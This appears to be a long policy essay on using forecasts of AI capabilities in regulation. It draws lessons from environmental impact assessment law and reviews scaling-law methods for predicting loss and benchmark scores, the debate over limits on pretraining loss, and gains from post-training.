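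Canadian courts have asked assessors to explain such judgements. The assessment of Imperial Oil's Kearl oil sands project forecast that the project would release 0.5 percent of Canada's annual greenhouse gas emissions, and concluded that it was unlikely to have significant adverse effects. The Federal Court held that the assessment had not explained why that amount was insignificant. It ordered the assessors to add a rationale but left them free to reach the same conclusion.

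### Why US agencies can ignore an accurate prediction

US federal law gives agencies even more freedom. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1989, concerned a planned ski resort in Washington State. The US Forest Service estimated that the resort and nearby development might reduce the local deer herd by 15 percent. The state's wildlife agency put the herd at more than 30,000 and thought it could shrink by over 50 percent. The Forest Service reported both views in its impact statement and approved a permit for a resort that could hold 8,200 skiers at a time.

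An appeals court required a complete mitigation plan and, if important information was unavailable, an analysis of the worst case. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both requirements. It said that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if the entire herd would be lost, because the National Environmental Policy Act forbids only "uninformed" decisions, not unwise ones. The permit's legality therefore did not depend on whether the 15 percent or the 50 percent forecast was more accurate.

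The U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) went further in protecting agencies from challenges to their predictions. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, had approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the Board had not fully analysed the effects of the extra drilling and refining the line might cause. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that ruling, although three did not join the main opinion.

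That opinion calls the Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" and says judges should be especially deferential about an agency's predictions. Even if an impact statement is deficient, a court need not overturn the project's approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after a fuller analysis. Someone who proves that a forecast was badly wrong may therefore also have to show that a better one could have changed the agency's decision. That will usually be difficult if American officials behave like the British planning officers.

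Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changes. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the existing standards or created new ones. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* welcomes the decision and points out that the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of a challenge under the Act. In *Repealing Environmental Laws Magna Carta*, Lazarus (2025) fears that the Court's reasoning could help unravel environmental law more broadly.

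The White House Council on Environmental Quality also repealed the government's common rules for writing impact statements in 2025 and made the repeal final in January 2026, so agencies now rely mainly on the Act itself and their own procedures. At the time of the Methow case, the Council's rules required agencies to seek comments on a draft and to discuss responsible opposing views in the final statement, which helped put the state's estimate of deer losses in front of the public. Agencies can keep these steps in their own procedures, but the Council no longer requires them to.

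### Laws that let a prediction stop a project

Under other laws, the prediction itself can block a project. The Endangered Species Act requires US agencies to ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardise the survival of a protected species. In 1978 the Supreme Court applied the law to stop the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee, because officials expected the dam to wipe out the snail darter, a small fish. Congress exempted the dam the next year. Biologists later found the fish in other streams, so the forecast that had briefly stopped the dam was wrong.

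The EU's Habitats Directive goes further by resolving doubt against the developer. If a project is likely to have a significant effect on a protected site, the authority may approve it only after establishing that the project won't harm the site's integrity. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this to mean that no reasonable scientific doubt may remain. A project that fails this test can still go ahead if it has no alternative and serves an overriding public interest, but the government must then take measures elsewhere to compensate for the damage.

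A vague or uncertain prediction can therefore lead the EU to refuse a developer permission, while a US agency can disclose the uncertainty and proceed. This gives European developers a reason to pay for better studies, but applying the EU approach to training runs would be harsh while forecasts are poor. In the earlier example with a median error of 21 points, no forecast was low enough to clear a run with even 95 percent confidence. If the rule required no reasonable doubt, officials would have to block every such run or start using the exception routinely.

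### What assessment achieves anyway

An assessment may change a project even when it doesn't change the decision. British studies found that developers altered the design in about half to two-thirds of cases, mostly in modest ways. In one early study, 47 percent of projects had minor changes and 11 percent had major ones. Ortolano and Shepherd explain that assessments commonly lead to suggested mitigation, and seldom to a different site or size, because assessors often start after the developer has made the main choices. In some cases construction had already begun. A capability forecast filed after a company has reserved its chips would probably also lead to better safeguards more often than to a smaller training run.

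Other people can also use the predictions. Much of the expected harm to the Methow deer came from houses and roads outside the national forest, where the Forest Service had no power over land use. The county had that power, and the impact statement gave it notice and suggested zoning changes. Similarly, a government that cannot stop a training run could use a forecast of strong hacking ability to prepare hospitals and power companies.

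Ortolano and Shepherd also credit US law with opening federal agencies to public scrutiny, partly because citizens could obtain documents and sue. In the large Dutch study, 65 percent of the assessments had indirect effects, such as new skills or changed values. Cashmore and colleagues suspect that EIA helps sustainable development more than people usually assume, partly through such slow changes inside governments and companies. This is plausible, but very little research has tested it.

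Whether predictions change approvals depends a lot on who has power within the government. In Kenya, ministries responsible for economic development objected so strongly to environmental assessment that the environmental unit could promote it only for private industrial projects unconnected to those ministries.

### What it costs

The Council on Environmental Quality calculated that US impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years from the first official notice to the decision. The final statements it measured averaged more than 600 pages. The Board's statement on the Uinta Basin railway ran to more than 3,600 pages, but the Board approved the line in December 2021, the year after it received the application. The lawsuit took longer, and construction had still not begun when the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025.

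The Court's majority argued that aggressive judges had caused this kind of delay across the country, because agencies afraid of losing in court wrote ever longer statements. In 2023 Congress had already limited most statements to 150 pages and two years. The average times don't show how much delay the assessments caused, since agencies and developers often work on other permits and funding during the same period.

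When the Dutch researchers asked whether an assessment's added value had made up for its cost and time, people reported a large net benefit for 14 percent of projects, a reasonable one for 26 percent, a small one for 30 percent and none for the other 30 percent. Bond et al. (2024) argue that a much more streamlined process with more accurate and complete data could protect the environment better. For AI, even the two-year limit would be far too long, because a developer may plan, train and replace a model in less time.

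### Who has to act on the forecast

The earlier cost model shows how much the regulator's response matters. Suppose again that one run in ten crosses a dangerous threshold, a precaution costs 1, an unprotected crossing costs 100, and the regulator takes precautions only after a warning. Without any precautions, the average cost is 10 per run. A perfect forecast reduces that only to about 9 if the regulator acts on one warning in ten. A much worse forecast, which misses four crossings in ten and gives false alarms on a fifth of the safe runs, reduces it to about 4.2 if the regulator acts on every warning.

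A rule anchored on a forecast should therefore specify the test, the threshold, which official must act, what they must do and by when. It should also set out in advance whether uncertainty or the abilities of rival models can excuse a forecast above the threshold, and leave that judgement to someone the developer doesn't pay. There may be good reasons to allow exceptions, as the EU does for protected sites, but the official who grants one should have to publish the forecast and explain the decision.

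Once a forecast has fixed consequences, though, the developer has more reason to lower it. Assessors in British Columbia could report that an effect would exceed a threshold because they could still call it insignificant. Without that option, some would probably have chosen assumptions that kept the prediction below the threshold. A regulator that makes forecasts binding therefore has to check how developers produce them and compare them with what the finished models can do. If officials remain free to ignore the forecasts, greater accuracy will mainly help outsiders who use them to prepare.

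## Forecasting loss and test scores from smaller training runs

Extrapolating from small trial runs predicts pretraining loss well but test scores less reliably. Most capability thresholds concern abilities that are closer to a test score than to a loss.

### From small models to a forecast

The usual method has five steps:

1. The engineers train a ladder of small models, each with several times the compute of the last, using the same method and data as the planned run.
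2. They fit a scaling law to the final losses, usually L(C) = E + aC^(−b), where L is the loss and C the training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is the part that compute can remove. Its size depends on a, and b sets how fast it shrinks.
3. They put the planned compute into the formula, which gives a forecast of the loss.
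4. They fit a second curve that links loss to the score on a particular test. This curve is usually S-shaped, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near the maximum.
5. They read the forecast score off that curve.

This example uses invented numbers. The largest of a company's small models used 10²¹ FLOP and reached a loss of 2.6. The loss cannot fall below E = 1.6, so more compute can reduce it by at most 1.0. The true exponent b is 0.10, but the engineers estimate 0.09 and get everything else right. The test score, in percent, is 100/(1 + e^(10(L − 2.1))), where L is the loss.

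| Planned compute, relative to the largest small model | Forecast loss | Actual loss | Forecast score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.413 | 2.394 | 4% | 5% |
| 100 times | 2.261 | 2.231 | 17% | 21% |
| 1,000 times | 2.137 | 2.101 | 41% | 50% |
| 10,000 times | 2.037 | 1.998 | 65% | 73% |

The error in the forecast loss doubles from the top row to the bottom row. At 1,000 times the compute, it is still under 2 percent, but the forecast test score is 9 points too low. If a rule required stronger safeguards at 45 points, the company would forecast a score below the threshold and train a model that scores above it.

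Choosing the wrong formula can distort a forecast more than a small error in the exponent. If the engineers left out E and extrapolated a simple power law from their models at 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, they would forecast a loss of 1.96 and a score of 81 percent at 1,000 times the compute. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page with fits for a family of open models, includes E because a fit without it predicts too low a loss at very large compute.

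The usual statistical ranges around a forecast are too narrow because they assume that the formula is correct and that the errors follow a normal distribution. Both assumptions tend to fail in extrapolation. In a simulation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, standard 95 percent intervals contained the true losses only 61 percent of the time beyond the range of the fitted models. A regulator that used such an interval as a safety margin would see far more misses than it had planned for.

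### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

The best-known public forecasts are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It fitted a scaling law with an irreducible loss term (E) to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any results from that run, and the final loss matched closely. The report includes a graph of the match but does not give the error as a number.

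OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It registered these forecasts before training ended, using only information available before the run. For each problem, the engineers took the logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. They averaged these logarithms over a group of problems and found that the negative of the average fell as a power law in compute.

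The GPT-4 Technical Report sorted the problems into six groups by how hard smaller models found them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. The report left out the 15 hardest problems because nobody can estimate a pass rate from models that almost never pass. A regulator would care most about problems like those 15, since a new dangerous ability is likely to be one that smaller models lacked.

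OpenAI also gave an example of an ability that remained hard to predict, the one tested by Hindsight Neglect. In this test, a model has to say whether a bet was worth taking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in all the examples the model sees first, good bets win and bad bets lose. The model then gets a good bet that lost or a bad one that won, and should judge it by the odds, not the result. Larger models had been getting worse at this, probably because they were better at picking up the misleading pattern. Anyone extending that trend would have forecast a further decline, but GPT-4 did well.

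These forecasts are still unusual, because a leading developer made them for a frontier model before it knew the results. But outsiders can't check them properly, because OpenAI released them together with the results and kept the model's size and training compute secret. It said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before future large runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Most of the later public evidence comes from researchers working with much smaller models.

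### Loss forecasts registered in advance

Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, has made a loss forecast that outsiders can check. It built a series of increasingly large models called Delphi and registered a forecast for the largest, which has 25 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and used 10²³ FLOP. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one of the smaller models, the forecast was within 0.2 percent of the final loss and needed a three-hundredth of the largest model's compute. In the invented example above, an error that size would change the score by about one point.

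In May, Liang (2026) reported another test in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. The team had preregistered a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. The finished model achieved a lower loss than forecast, which matters to a regulator because it means the forecast underestimated the model.

There are only two runs, and each used just a hundredth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Still, they are evidence that a careful team can forecast loss very accurately when it keeps its method fixed.

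### Why scores are harder to predict

The most serious difficulty arises when all the small models score near zero. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the Delphi models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Every model trained with less than 10²² FLOP got between 0.5 and 2 percent right, and the largest got 25.9 percent. The small models' scores give almost no information about when scores will start to rise or how steeply. If a developer forecasts a low score on a cyberattack test because all its small models scored zero, the regulator has very little evidence that the large model will score low too.

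Tests also have a ceiling. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, a better model can't score much higher, and a few mislabelled questions may keep even a perfect model below 100 percent. A score near the top of a test is therefore a poor threshold to forecast.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes part of the difficulty of forecasting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 30 to 40 percent but also raises that of one wrong answer from 20 to 45 percent, it now gets the question wrong, even though it has become better at predicting the right answer. An engineer forecasting the score therefore has to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

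The link between loss and score also depends on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites research in which models trained on the same data had the same abilities at the same loss, even when their size or design differed. Developers often change the data between models, so a curve fitted to last year's models may not apply to this year's.

#### How often scores follow a simple curve

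Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study to see how scores changed as pretraining loss fell. Only 18, or 39 percent, followed a smooth, predictable trend. On the others, scores either fell, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, or hardly changed.

This standard is strict because it counts a score that stays flat and then climbs steeply as irregular, even though a more flexible curve might describe it well. The researchers also classified existing results from small models rather than forecasting new ones, so the 39 percent isn't a success rate for forecasts. But it does show that a developer can't assume scores on a given test will follow a regular trend.

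Small choices by the experimenter can change the results. Lourie and colleagues used a question-answering test to compare models trained on two collections of web text. Which collection seemed better depended on whether they measured loss on ordinary web pages or on computer code. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell irregularly in one set of experiments but improved smoothly in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. A developer could therefore choose the set-up that gives the lowest forecast.

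### Going straight from compute to score

Forecasting in two stages gives errors two chances to enter. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted scores directly to compute. Their formula is

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the score as a fraction between 0 and 1, and A and α are different for each test. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero. If a model scores 37 percent and α is 0.2, ten times the compute should raise the score to 53 percent and a hundred times should raise it to 67 percent.

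The Apple team trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 common benchmarks. It fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted the scores of larger models it had left out. The average error was about 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-stage method.

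This result looks much better than the findings of Lourie and colleagues, but the two are compatible. The Apple team controlled the data and the training method, chose well-known tests, and predicted models at most 6.7 times larger than those used to fit its formula. It also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing. The formula therefore describes how an ability grows after it appears, but gives little help in forecasting when one will appear.

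The training data mattered here too. When Krajewski and colleagues trained similar models only on C4, a collection of web text, the models did no better than guessing on code and maths. They also point out that they reported average errors, not calibrated ranges, and didn't model the effects of post-training, which the next section covers.

### Using hints to get past the floor

If small models can't solve any of the problems, researchers can make the problems easier. Van Adrichem and colleagues did this by giving models part of a correct solution, either the first part or the whole solution with some words hidden. With half the words visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7 percent on GSM8K.

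The researchers found that scores rose smoothly as they gave models bigger hints, and that a bigger hint had much the same effect as a bigger model. They could therefore use only small models to fit a single S-shaped curve relating scores to compute and hint size. To forecast a large model's score on the real test, they entered its compute and set the hint size to zero.

The most impressive result used a third kind of hint, in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each word of the small model's answer. The method used models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP to forecast the GSM8K score of the model with 1,000 times as much compute, and was accurate to within 3 points. The standard method's forecast was 13 points too low. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOP took far more compute but reduced that error only to 12 points.

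The standard method can also forecast scores that are too high. Using the two smallest models in the Qwen2.5 family, it forecast that the largest would score almost 100 percent on a hard mathematics competition. The actual score was 12 percent, and the hinted forecast from the same two models was off by only 3 points. Errors caused by the floor can therefore go either way, so a regulator can't correct them by adding a fixed number of points.

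The overall improvement, from a median error of 21 points to 4.3, comes from a selected set of cases. Van Adrichem and colleagues left out of their main comparison any family in which every model scored above zero, because the standard method needs no correction there. They therefore studied the cases where the floor causes trouble, while the Apple team removed the models near the floor. This difference largely explains why the standard method had a median error of 21 points in their comparison but an average error of 2 in the Apple team's work.

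The hinted forecasts also needed repeated training runs. Two models that differ only in their random starting values can get noticeably different scores, so the researchers averaged over several models at most compute levels. This reduced the average error on the Delphi ladder from 10.2 points to 3.3. A regulator should therefore ask how many models a developer trained at each step of its ladder, because a forecast from single runs could have three times the error that the published method suggests.

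### Forecasts made during a run

Some of the lowest published errors come from forecasts made after training has begun. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 training runs. The network uses the first 20 percent of a new run to predict how the scores will change over the rest. Across 66 tests, its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to each test, even though those curves were given the later losses.

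The network also gives a range for each forecast. Its 80 percent ranges contained 77.6 percent of the actual scores, which is good calibration and rare in this field. The network worked on models of up to 12 billion parameters, about ten times larger than any it had learned from.

An error of 2 points is less impressive when scores hardly vary. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, always guessing the training models' average score gave an error of 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the S-shaped curves and 2.0 for the neural network. A developer that reports a small average error should therefore also report the error of a constant guess, for the same reason that Finley's 96.6 percent was a poor result for tornado forecasts.

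Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used a different method to get information from models that can't yet solve a problem. They gave the model a worked solution and measured how well it predicted each next word. A model may get better at predicting the correct steps even while it still fails to solve the problem itself.

The researchers used versions of one 7-billion-parameter model from early in its pretraining to forecast its scores on ten multiple-choice tests after roughly 18 times as much training. Their method's typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on loss and 5.5 for forecasts based on compute. Its accuracy varied a lot between tests. It was almost exactly right on MMLU but 7 points off on a set of elementary science questions, where the forecast from compute alone was almost perfect.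 On harder reasoning tests, the researchers extrapolated their measure of agreement with the worked solution but did not forecast the scores.

The same measure was very good at choosing training data. With about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute, it picked the better of two datasets more than 85 percent of the time. This only requires ranking the datasets correctly, so a developer could do it very well and still be poor at predicting how capable the resulting model will be, which is what a capability threshold requires.

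Both methods could help a regulator that asks for updates during a run, for instance before a planned pause.

### A ceiling drawn from released models

A regulator may care more about the highest score a model could plausibly reach than about its most likely score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of post-trained open models to estimate this ceiling, defined as the score that 98 percent of models stay below at a given level of pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling was 54 percent on a set of hard maths problems and 83 percent on a test of following instructions.

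They then checked whether a ceiling fitted to models from one period would hold for models released in the next, usually about three months later. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the ceiling was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent, so at most 4 percent exceeded it, twice the intended share. That is fairly good for a method that uses only a model's compute.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the ceiling on the maths test for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 percent in 2022, when their data start, to 94 percent in 2026, when they end. On MMLU-Pro, a test that relies more on knowledge, the ceiling rose from 15 to 52 percent. Anyone who concluded from the early models that 13 billion parameters were too few for hard mathematics would have been badly wrong within four years.

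Their check also covered only compute levels that appeared in both periods, so it shows how long a ceiling lasts for models of familiar sizes but does not test whether the ceiling extends to a model larger than any before it.

### How close these tests come to a real forecast

A forecast for a regulator would be about a frontier model that nobody has trained yet. The table shows how far the published tests are from that situation.

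| Work | Result known at the time of the forecast? | Largest model | Extrapolation beyond the fitted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, loss | No | GPT-4, compute undisclosed | 10,000 times the compute |
| OpenAI, coding | No | GPT-4, compute undisclosed | 1,000 times |
| Marin, loss | No | 10²³ FLOP | 300 times |
| Lourie and colleagues | Yes, a study of existing fits | Small research models | None |
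| Krajewski and colleagues | Yes, but left out of the fit | 17 billion parameters, about 4 × 10²² FLOP | Up to 6.7 times |
| Hu and colleagues | Yes, but left out of the fit | 12 billion parameters | 5 times, within a run |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, but left out of the fit | Thousands of open models | None in compute, about three months in time |
| Patel and colleagues | Yes, but left out of the fit | 7 billion parameters | 18 times, within a run |
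| van Adrichem and colleagues | Yes, but left out of the fit | 10²³ FLOP on the Delphi ladder | 1,000 times |

Leaving a known result out of the fit is a fair test of a formula, but it is easier than forecasting an unknown result, because researchers can see which methods work before deciding which to feature. For example, van Adrichem and colleagues report that hints from a stronger model gave poor forecasts for the post-trained families they tried, so they used the simpler hints for those families. A developer forecasting its next model would have to choose a method before knowing the result.

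The models also used far less compute than frontier models. California's law begins at 10²⁶ operations, 1,000 times the compute of the largest Delphi model. A leading developer wouldn't need to extrapolate that far, because it can start from its own recent models and train much larger test models. Its private forecasts may well be better than any published ones, but a regulator can't know this without seeing both the forecasts and the results.

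None of these studies forecasts a test of dangerous abilities. The closest is HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises that are very different from breaking into a computer network. Tests of long, multi-step tasks are expensive to repeat for every model in a ladder. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. They suggest, but haven't tried, replaying the first part of a successful attack as a hint and letting the model finish it, which might give small models a score above zero.

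## What a forecast made before training leaves out

A developer can forecast a model's pretraining loss to within a fraction of a percent and still be badly wrong about what the finished model can do. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic debated how much this matters, after Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using loss to limit training.

### A limit on loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released OpenAI's loss figures and argued that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure of progress. The main proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), is that companies agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed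 evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and said Pachocki's measure could serve as the yardstick. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

OpenAI calls its measure log-perplexity. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) explains how to calculate it. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in a text the model hasn't seen, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, then averages the results. OpenAI used code from its own codebase as the text. The table takes its losses from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and converts each one back into a typical probability.

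| | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Companies that applied a loss limit before a run would be relying on a forecast of loss, which is the easiest kind to get right. Marin's preregistered forecast for its Delphi model was within 0.2 percent of the final loss. At a loss of 0.70, that error would be about 0.001, so a developer would need only a very small safety margin.

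It is much harder to know what a model with a loss of 0.70 could do. Pachocki writes that he doesn't know which abilities will appear in that range and that developers may not be testing for them yet. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

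### Similar losses, different abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December and published Anthropic's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to using it as a limit is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

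His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives the figures. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

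GPT-4.5 has clearly the lowest loss but only the third-highest index score. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which scored 12 points higher. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about sixteen months of progress if this index has a similar scale to Epoch AI's original one, which rose by 16.6 points a year at the frontier. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller gap, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with almost the same loss.

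Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. A model with a very low loss must have learned a lot from its training data, and a competent developer can bring much of that out. A model with a mediocre loss might still become very capable through reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5's score fits this view, since it was higher than GPT-4o's but well below those of the two models OpenAI had trained to reason at length.

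A loss forecast is much more useful for justifying extra precautions than for waiving them. A regulator could reasonably require extra tests for any run with a very low forecast loss. But to excuse a developer from a precaution, the regulator needs confidence that the model will stay below a capability threshold, and no loss forecast can provide that, however accurate.

A badly post-trained model might score below even the lower bound, because the bound describes what a developer could get the model to do. The loss also has to be measured on text relevant to the capability being forecast, since training on more code lowers the loss on code without necessarily improving the model at biology.

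### Pachocki's own caveats

Pachocki acknowledges most of these problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, summarise the four limitations he names:

- Losses are hard to compare between companies.
- A loss figure is detached from tests that someone could act on.
- Loss leaves out progress made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that a model could reach.

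Companies' losses are hard to compare partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, they will report losses of 0.90 and 0.69. The second model would appear to be in Pachocki's transformative range and the first far outside it. Testers can fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all companies.

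Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assessed a simple version of the proposal in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They support it but prefer other ways of slowing AI. One reason is that researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods while the limit was in force. If a company later broke the limit, or the industry relaxed it, the company could apply all those methods at once and catch up very quickly. A company might also find ways to manipulate its loss figure.

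They also think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, a developer could forecast every loss correctly and still give no warning of the most important new ability.

### What post-training adds

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that nearly all the company's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. A capability forecast based on loss alone would have predicted very little improvement.

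The most careful estimate of how much post-training adds comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, which covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's pretrained version, then fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from that loss and the model's release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that gain would have happened without any improvement in loss.

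A regulator could add the 6.9 points to a forecast as a rough allowance. If a developer's formula comes from models finished a year ago and predicts an index score of 150 from the forecast loss, 157 would be a better guess. But the figure may be too low for leading companies. The three Sonnet models gained 10 points in about eight months with almost no change in loss. Ivanov also warns that his result might not hold for closed models under a loss limit. Such a limit would give companies more reason to focus on post-training. Kaplan lists this as another drawback because he thinks reinforcement learning could be the more dangerous way to make progress.

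The allowance is also an average across many abilities, so it can't replace a forecast for a particular one. Post-training improves whatever the developer chooses to train. If a company decides halfway through a project to train its model on thousands of security exercises, the forecast of the model's cyberattack ability can become obsolete even though the pretraining run hasn't changed. A forecast should therefore list the developer's planned post-training, and the developer should file a new forecast if the plan changes.

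### Computing power at the time of use

Reasoning models can work on a problem for seconds or for hours. On many tests, letting a model use 100 times as much computing power per problem raises its score from about 20 to about 80 percent, although some combinations of model and test level off earlier. If the score follows the usual S-shaped curve, ten times the computing power is enough to reach 50 percent. A forecast of 20 percent that is correct for the developer's standard setting could therefore be far too low for a user who gives the model ten times as much computing power.

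Pretraining loss can't capture any gain from letting a model reason in writing before it answers. Pachocki notes that this reasoning doesn't reduce the model's log-perplexity, which measures only how well the model predicts the next token of an existing text.

The score also depends on the other parts of elicitation, so a developer should forecast several scores, for example one at a normal budget with simple tools and another at 100 times that budget with the best tools available. The regulator could then compare the highest forecast with the threshold.

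### A forecast from February 2025

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) made separate forecasts for different levels of elicitation, and enough time has passed to check some of them. The researchers compared six ways of predicting test scores on past models. Some predicted a score directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. The researchers chose a method that used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which is based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and then used that rating to predict its score.

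"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" applied its forecasting method to three tests of AI agents: SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems; Cybench, a set of hacking exercises; and RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research. It forecast that at the start of 2026, agents with little elicitation (work to draw out a model's abilities) would solve 54 percent of SWE-Bench Verified and the best agents 87 percent.

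In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9 percent on the test, about the best result at the time. The model scored 74.4 percent on the test's own leaderboard for a deliberately simple agent that can only type commands into a terminal. That leaderboard is the closest public counterpart to the low-elicitation forecast.

| SWE-Bench Verified, start of 2026 | Forecast | Result | Error (result minus forecast) |
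|---|---|---|---|
| Little elicitation | 54% | 74.4% | +20 points |
| Best agents | 87% | 80.9% | −6 points |

The forecast for the best agents was fairly good, given that it was made almost a year ahead in a fast-moving field. Part of the error may come from the test. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-Bench Verified in February 2026, after finding that faulty checks rejected correct solutions to many of the problems that models still failed. If these faults made a score of 87 percent harder to reach, the forecast was better than it looks.

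The low-elicitation forecast was much less accurate, and it was too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. With a threshold of 70 percent, a regulator relying on it would have cleared a model that easily crossed the threshold. Pimpale and colleagues had expected good elicitation to add 33 points, but it added about 6. This is probably because developers began using reinforcement learning to teach models to work as agents, so even a simple set-up brought out most of the ability. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because their method left out recent advances from using more compute while a model works, and this proved true only of the low-elicitation forecast.

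Forecasts of Cybench and RE-Bench scores are harder to check, because the scores depend heavily on the set-up. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 percent of Cybench problems with ten attempts at each, compared with 35.9 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in the month of the forecast. An agent with one attempt would score lower, so an auditor can't use the 76.5 percent to judge a forecast about single attempts. RE-Bench scores depend on how many hours the agent gets and whether the tester keeps the best of several runs.

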